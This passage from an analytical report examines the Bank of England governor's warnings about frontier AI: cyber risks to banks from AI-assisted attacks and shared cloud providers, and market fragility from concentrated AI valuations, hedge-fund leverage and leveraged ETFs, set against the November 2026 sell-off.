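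The NCSC said the victims came from "multiple sectors", but Martin named no bank among them. This is only slightly reassuring, since banks have good reasons not to disclose attacks they stopped. Bailey's claim about market confidence remains untested, because no reported AI-assisted attack has led customers or investors to lose trust in banks generally.

### Supervisors' assessments

Three months before Bailey wrote to the G20, British authorities made a stronger claim than his. On 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said that frontier models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and scale and lower cost. The authorities cited no supporting test in their statement, and neither did Abdulla (2026), who reported the claim in *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*. AISI's results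 made the claim reasonable for single tasks, but nobody had yet shown that it held for a complete attack on a defended network.

The FCA and the other two bodies wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to set a strategy. They also told firms to consider their insurance, to budget for the extra exposure from systems that suppliers no longer support, and to keep track of outside software, including open-source code. In a footnote, however, they said they were not introducing new expectations. They were reminding firms of existing rules, so the statement is good evidence that they were worried, but not that they had tightened supervision.

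Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called the advance in AI's cyber abilities her "most proximate financial stability concern" in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that stronger defences at individual firms were essential but not enough. She also wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely, test its effects in advance, and work out with industry how to respond.

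Breeden raised three ideas, as questions, for restoring service after an attack. One bank could take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in its "Power Banking" programme in 2022. Important firms could keep a completely separate backup system, or they could prepare to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal". Two months later Bailey stressed the importance of "bare metal" recovery in his letter to ministers, but neither he nor Breeden published an estimate of what it would cost or which firms would need it.

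Breeden works under Bailey at the Bank, which also signed the May statement, but agencies and governments outside the Bank had reached similar views. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 17 June the G7 leaders, citing the rapid advance of frontier models, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI in the financial sector. They also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information. All seven countries belong to the G20, so their ministers already had instructions to discuss frontier AI when they travelled to Asheville, where the G20 omitted the term from its statement.

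The official language became stronger in the autumn. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely that it would fundamentally change their goals. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, its chief executive warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy result, the centre published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. These forecasts deserve some weight because the people making them have access to secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

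### An example with a shared cloud provider

Suppose six of a country's 20 banks run their payment systems on the same cloud provider, and attackers disable it on the morning of payday. The six banks cannot send salaries or settle what they owe. A seventh bank uses a different provider and still works, but it was expecting $300 million from the six by noon and needs $250 million of that for its own payments. It has to use its reserves or borrow from the central bank. By evening, customers of the other 13 banks have seen the news, and some of them withdraw cash in case their bank is next.

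Each of the six banks has a plan to rebuild its systems from bare metal in two days, with help from the provider's engineers. But the engineers can help only two banks at a time, so the first pair is back after two days, the second after four and the last after six. A supervisor who had checked the plans one by one would have found that each bank could recover in two days.

Sharing a provider also makes it more likely that banks will suffer outages together. If each of the six ran its own systems and had an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year, the chance of all six having one that year would be one in a trillion. If they all depended on one provider with a 1% chance of failing, the chance would be 1%. If AI doubled the chance of a successful attack on the provider, that would rise to 2%, and no bank could lower it by improving its own passwords or patching.

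The same kind of disruption can happen without an attacker. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations, and Breeden cited it as a case in which a fix caused the damage. Banks depended on shared suppliers before AI, but AI may make a supplier's failure more likely, both by helping attackers and by forcing suppliers to issue more fixes in less time.

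### Attackers and defenders

The ministers at Asheville mentioned AI in cyber security only as a way to strengthen resilience, and there is good evidence that it can do this. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits so that they could find flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. By the autumn, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

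Some of this increase probably reflects the extra money and attention rather than a better model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had already used other AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging for defenders, since it suggests that well-checked software can run short of easy flaws. But many banks also rely on older, private code that has had far less scrutiny.

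*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government is trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. AISI used the models to search its cloud systems for faulty settings and fixed what it found. The approaches that took more human work gave the most useful results, so a bank that buys access to a good model will still need skilled staff to get much from it.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least at first, because defenders could not yet rely on AI systems to act on their own. At a bank, for example, a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system even once causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence.

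Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Breeden pointed out that attackers can study a published patch to identify the weakness it repairs, then attack firms that have not installed it. Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 40 days to turn the patch into an attack, the bank finishes ten days before they do. If AI cuts their time to two days, the bank is exposed for 28 days, even though a defender found the flaw first. The bank could use AI to speed up its own testing, but it would have to finish the whole process within two days to avoid being exposed.

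The ministers were right that AI can strengthen cyber resilience, but the benefit depends on how quickly firms can repair their systems and who has access to the best models. A large bank in Project Glasswing could search its software for flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. A small bank outside the project might have to wait for an open model, which criminals could download on the same day.

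## Market data on AI valuations and leverage

Bailey's warning about markets is easier to check than his warning about cyberattacks because central banks, the IMF and data companies regularly publish figures on share prices and borrowing. Those figures support most of what he wrote about high valuations, concentration and hedge funds. The evidence on leveraged ETFs was mixed when he wrote, but on 5 November these funds had to sell more US shares than on any other day since at least 2007. By late November, heavy losses on AI shares had not spread far into other markets.

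### Share prices and concentration

In its July report, which used data up to 25 June 2026, the Bank of England judged share prices partly by the excess CAPE yield. This is an index's average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, divided by its current price, minus the yield on government bonds after inflation. If an index stands at 4,000 and its companies have earned an average of 100 a year, the earnings yield is 2.5%. If bonds pay 2% after inflation, shareholders get only half a percentage point extra for taking much more risk.

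For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, this measure had been falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. Even without 30 companies closely tied to AI, it was around its lowest since 2007, so companies outside AI were expensive too. Shares in AI hardware makers had risen fastest, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gaining 97% between the start of the year and late June.

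The Bank of England also estimated that AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by value, up from about a quarter at the end of 2022. The S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, so these companies were worth roughly a quarter of the global total. If they all fell 20% and nothing else moved, the S&P 500 would fall about 10%. The Bank based its list on the holdings of funds that specialise in AI, which include companies with large businesses outside AI. Alphabet, for example, still earns most of its money from advertising. A narrower definition would give a lower share, but the rise since 2022 would probably still be steep.

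### Borrowing by hedge funds and AI companies

Hedge funds borrow money and shares from prime brokers, which are mostly large banks. The Bank of England said information from supervisors suggested that hedge funds' equity balances with these brokers had grown by about 40% worldwide in the year to June, to a record. The funds had also concentrated their positions in sectors such as semiconductors. Balances can grow because share prices rise, so the funds did not necessarily borrow 40% more for each dollar of their own. But the Bank also said that UK banks were providing more leverage through derivatives.

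Bailey feared that losses on shares could force such funds to sell government bonds. The IMF's April report, *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), had already named hedge funds and leveraged ETFs among the forced sellers that make bond markets fragile. Bailey runs the Bank of England but not the IMF, so the report supports his argument better than anything from the Bank. The IMF also estimated that hedge funds had about $1 trillion in the Treasury basis trade, in which a fund borrows for a short period to buy US government bonds, sells futures on them, and earns the small difference in price. If its lenders want their money back, the fund has to sell the bonds. Bailey's argument depends on how much of that $1 trillion belongs to funds that also hold AI shares, which the estimate doesn't show.

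The best figures on cross-investment come from *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF article published six weeks after the Asheville meeting. It reviewed 14 circular deals between AI companies since 2023. The recipients got about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and in return promised their backers $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if they spent all $950 billion on those promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. If they could not find it, their backers would lose on both the sales and the investments.

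These deals also make it harder to tell how much customers want AI. A cloud provider's sales may look strong partly because it has financed the buyer. In the foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

Cloud providers are also borrowing much more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report on the Bank of England's November assessment, put their AI-related bond issues at more than $305 billion for 2026, over twice the 2025 total. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. These commitments include guarantees and leases, such as a promise to rent a data centre for years from a separate company that borrows to build it. Most of the large cloud providers had low debt ratios and high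 credit ratings in July, so they can carry more debt than most companies, though their smaller partners may find it harder.

### How a leveraged ETF adds to a fall

A formula gives the amount a leveraged ETF has to trade each day. Let A be the fund's assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the index's return that day.

1. The fund starts with exposure of LA. A fund with $10 billion and a multiple of three has $30 billion.
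2. After the index moves, the exposure is worth LA(1 + r). If the index falls 5%, it drops to $28.5 billion.
3. The fund's own assets are now A(1 + Lr). It has lost $1.5 billion, which leaves $8.5 billion.
4. To get back to its multiple, the fund needs exposure of LA(1 + Lr), or three times $8.5 billion, which is $25.5 billion.
5. It has to trade the difference between steps 4 and 2, which simplifies to L(L − 1)rA. Here that is 3 × 2 × −5% × $10 billion, so it sells $3 billion.

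An ordinary index fund has a multiple of one, so the formula gives zero and the fund does not need to trade. The formula also works for inverse funds, which rise when the index falls and have negative multiples.

| Multiple | L(L − 1) | Sale by a $10 billion fund after a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fund) | 0 | None |
| 2 | 2 | $1 billion |
| 3 | 6 | $3 billion |
| −1 (inverse) | 2 | $1 billion |
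| −2 (inverse) | 6 | $3 billion |

Funds that bet on rising prices and funds that bet on falling prices both sell after a fall, so they do not cancel each other out.

Investors can add to these sales or offset them. A triple-leveraged fund has to sell another $3 billion of exposure if they withdraw $1 billion, and it buys $3 billion if they put in $1 billion because they think shares have become cheap.

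The effect on prices depends on the depth of the market. If each $1 billion of sales lowers the index by 0.01 percentage points, as it might in a deep market, the fund's $3 billion sale turns a 5% fall into one of about 5.03%. In a thin market, each $1 billion might lower the index by half a percentage point. The first $3 billion then lowers it by another 1.5 points, so the fund has to sell $900 million more, and the index falls again. When the selling stops, the fund has sold about $4.3 billion and the index is down about 7.1%. A fund that is harmless in a broad index on a normal day can therefore be dangerous in a few semiconductor shares when most buyers have gone.

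### The size of leveraged funds

Leveraged ETFs worldwide held $230 billion, about 1% of the $21.8 trillion in all ETFs, and took in a net $15.3 billion between January and July 2026, according to Glow's September column for LSEG. He saw no unusual pattern in the monthly flows and no significant increase in the funds' use. He described their market share as stable over three years, though his chart of assets covers only August 2024 to July 2026. He still called Bailey's warning "in general justified", because investors might sell these funds in large amounts during a sharp fall.

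In his own figures, however, leveraged ETFs' share of all ETF assets rose by two-fifths, from 0.94% at the end of March to 1.32% in June, before dropping back. That increase is worth roughly $80 billion, far more than investors added in the whole seven months, so most of it probably came from rising share prices. The Bank of England reported a significant recent increase in the funds' assets, especially in those holding AI shares, and put US leveraged equity ETFs at about $200 billion. Its data ended on 25 June, when leveraged ETFs' share of ETF assets was near its peak.

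Glow was mainly asking whether investors wanted more of these funds, and was right that demand had not surged. But that is weak evidence against Bailey's concern, because the danger he described depends on how much the funds hold. The formula includes assets and the multiple, but not inflows. A fund that doubles in size because AI shares have risen will sell twice as much after a given percentage fall, even if nobody has bought a new unit. The comparison with all ETFs is also too reassuring, since the other 99% of assets are mostly in funds that do not have to sell when prices fall.

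### The earnings case and the problem of timing

AI companies' share prices may be justified. The excess CAPE yield uses ten years of past earnings, so it makes any fast-growing company look expensive. If a company's shares cost 40 times its yearly profit and profit grows 30% a year, the same price will be about 18 times profit after three years, compared with about 30 times if profit grows 10% a year. Vamvakidis and Wu described the earnings growth of the companies leading the AI boom as exceptional, and strong results early in the year had led analysts to raise their forecasts.

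The Bank of England found that S&P 500 prices looked high even against the earnings analysts expected in three years' time. Buyers therefore needed strong growth to last beyond those three years, or had to accept low returns. Growth depends on companies building enough data centres, customers finding AI reliable and cheap enough to use widely, and lenders continuing to finance construction. Much of the debt so far runs for more than ten years, but a data centre may become outdated sooner if it cannot support new chips. The ECB reasonably described the earnings expectations behind current prices as "very ambitious", though some companies do meet ambitious expectations.

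Even if prices are too high, they need not fall at any particular time. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up asset prices. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, nearly quadrupled before it peaked in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen below its level at the time of the speech. The fall supported his concern, but an investor who sold right after the speech would have missed more than three years of gains. The S&P 500 rose about 10% between December 2025 and late June 2026, although Bailey had already warned about asset prices in October 2025.

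High prices last as long as enough investors expect good news or think they can sell to someone else. A fall needs a trigger, such as poor results from a large AI company, a failed bond sale or a serious cyberattack. Valuations are more useful for judging how far prices could fall, and leverage for judging how quickly.

### Share prices after the meeting

The sharpest one-day fall came on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months, and entered a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Nvidia lost 9.26%, and two other chipmakers, AMD and Micron, each lost more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described the losses as a wipeout for companies tied to building data centres.

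Morgan Stanley's derivatives team estimated that leveraged ETFs had to sell $57 billion of US shares that day, the most since its data began in 2007, according to 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), a Chinese news report. The estimate is plausible because funds with $200 billion of assets would have to sell about $22 billion of shares after a 5.52% fall if they all had a multiple of two, and about $66 billion if they all had a multiple of three. Funds tied to single shares such as Micron would have had to sell more. The estimate does not measure how much further the sales pushed prices down, which depended on how many buyers there were.

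US hedge funds that bet on some shares and against others also cut their net leverage by 5% that day, the fifth-largest daily drop since 2010, 金融界 reported. AI shares still made up 32% of these funds' total positions, although the funds held less of them than the companies' weight in the market would suggest. Individual investors sold heavily too, and their sales in the first 90 minutes were the second-largest since 2016.

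Two weeks later, the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, had its worst week since the Covid-19 crash of March 2020. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) attributed the fall to growing doubts about the returns on AI investment. Companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, though prices had partly recovered by 26 November, according to Morningstar.

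In its November report, the Bank of England concluded that existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves but that little of the stress had spread between markets. Hedge funds sold French government bonds, which contributed to higher yields, but the Bank linked the rise mainly to fiscal and political uncertainty, not to losses on AI shares. The market for UK government bonds worked normally.

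Events in November therefore supported the early steps in Bailey's argument. Doubts about AI pushed down a concentrated group of shares, and leveraged investors sold as prices fell. The later step, in which losses on shares force funds to sell government bonds, hardly occurred. That link may be weaker than he feared, or the shock may have been too small to test it. Hedge funds may also have had less to sell. Since June, the funds Morgan Stanley follows had cut their positions by 10.7% of their end-June value, the largest reduction in at least ten years.

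Bailey had made no prediction, so he could have been right about the weak points even if markets had stayed calm all autumn, because nothing would have tested them. The November falls did not confirm his warning, since shares can drop sharply without a wider crisis.

In July the Bank of England examined a much larger shock, in which doubts about AI's profitability cut US share prices by 45% over six quarters and made borrowing far more expensive for companies. UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario. The Bank judged that UK banks could cope because they had already passed stress tests at least as severe. US and UK government bond markets kept working well in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences for financial stability could have been more significant if those markets had also come under pressure.
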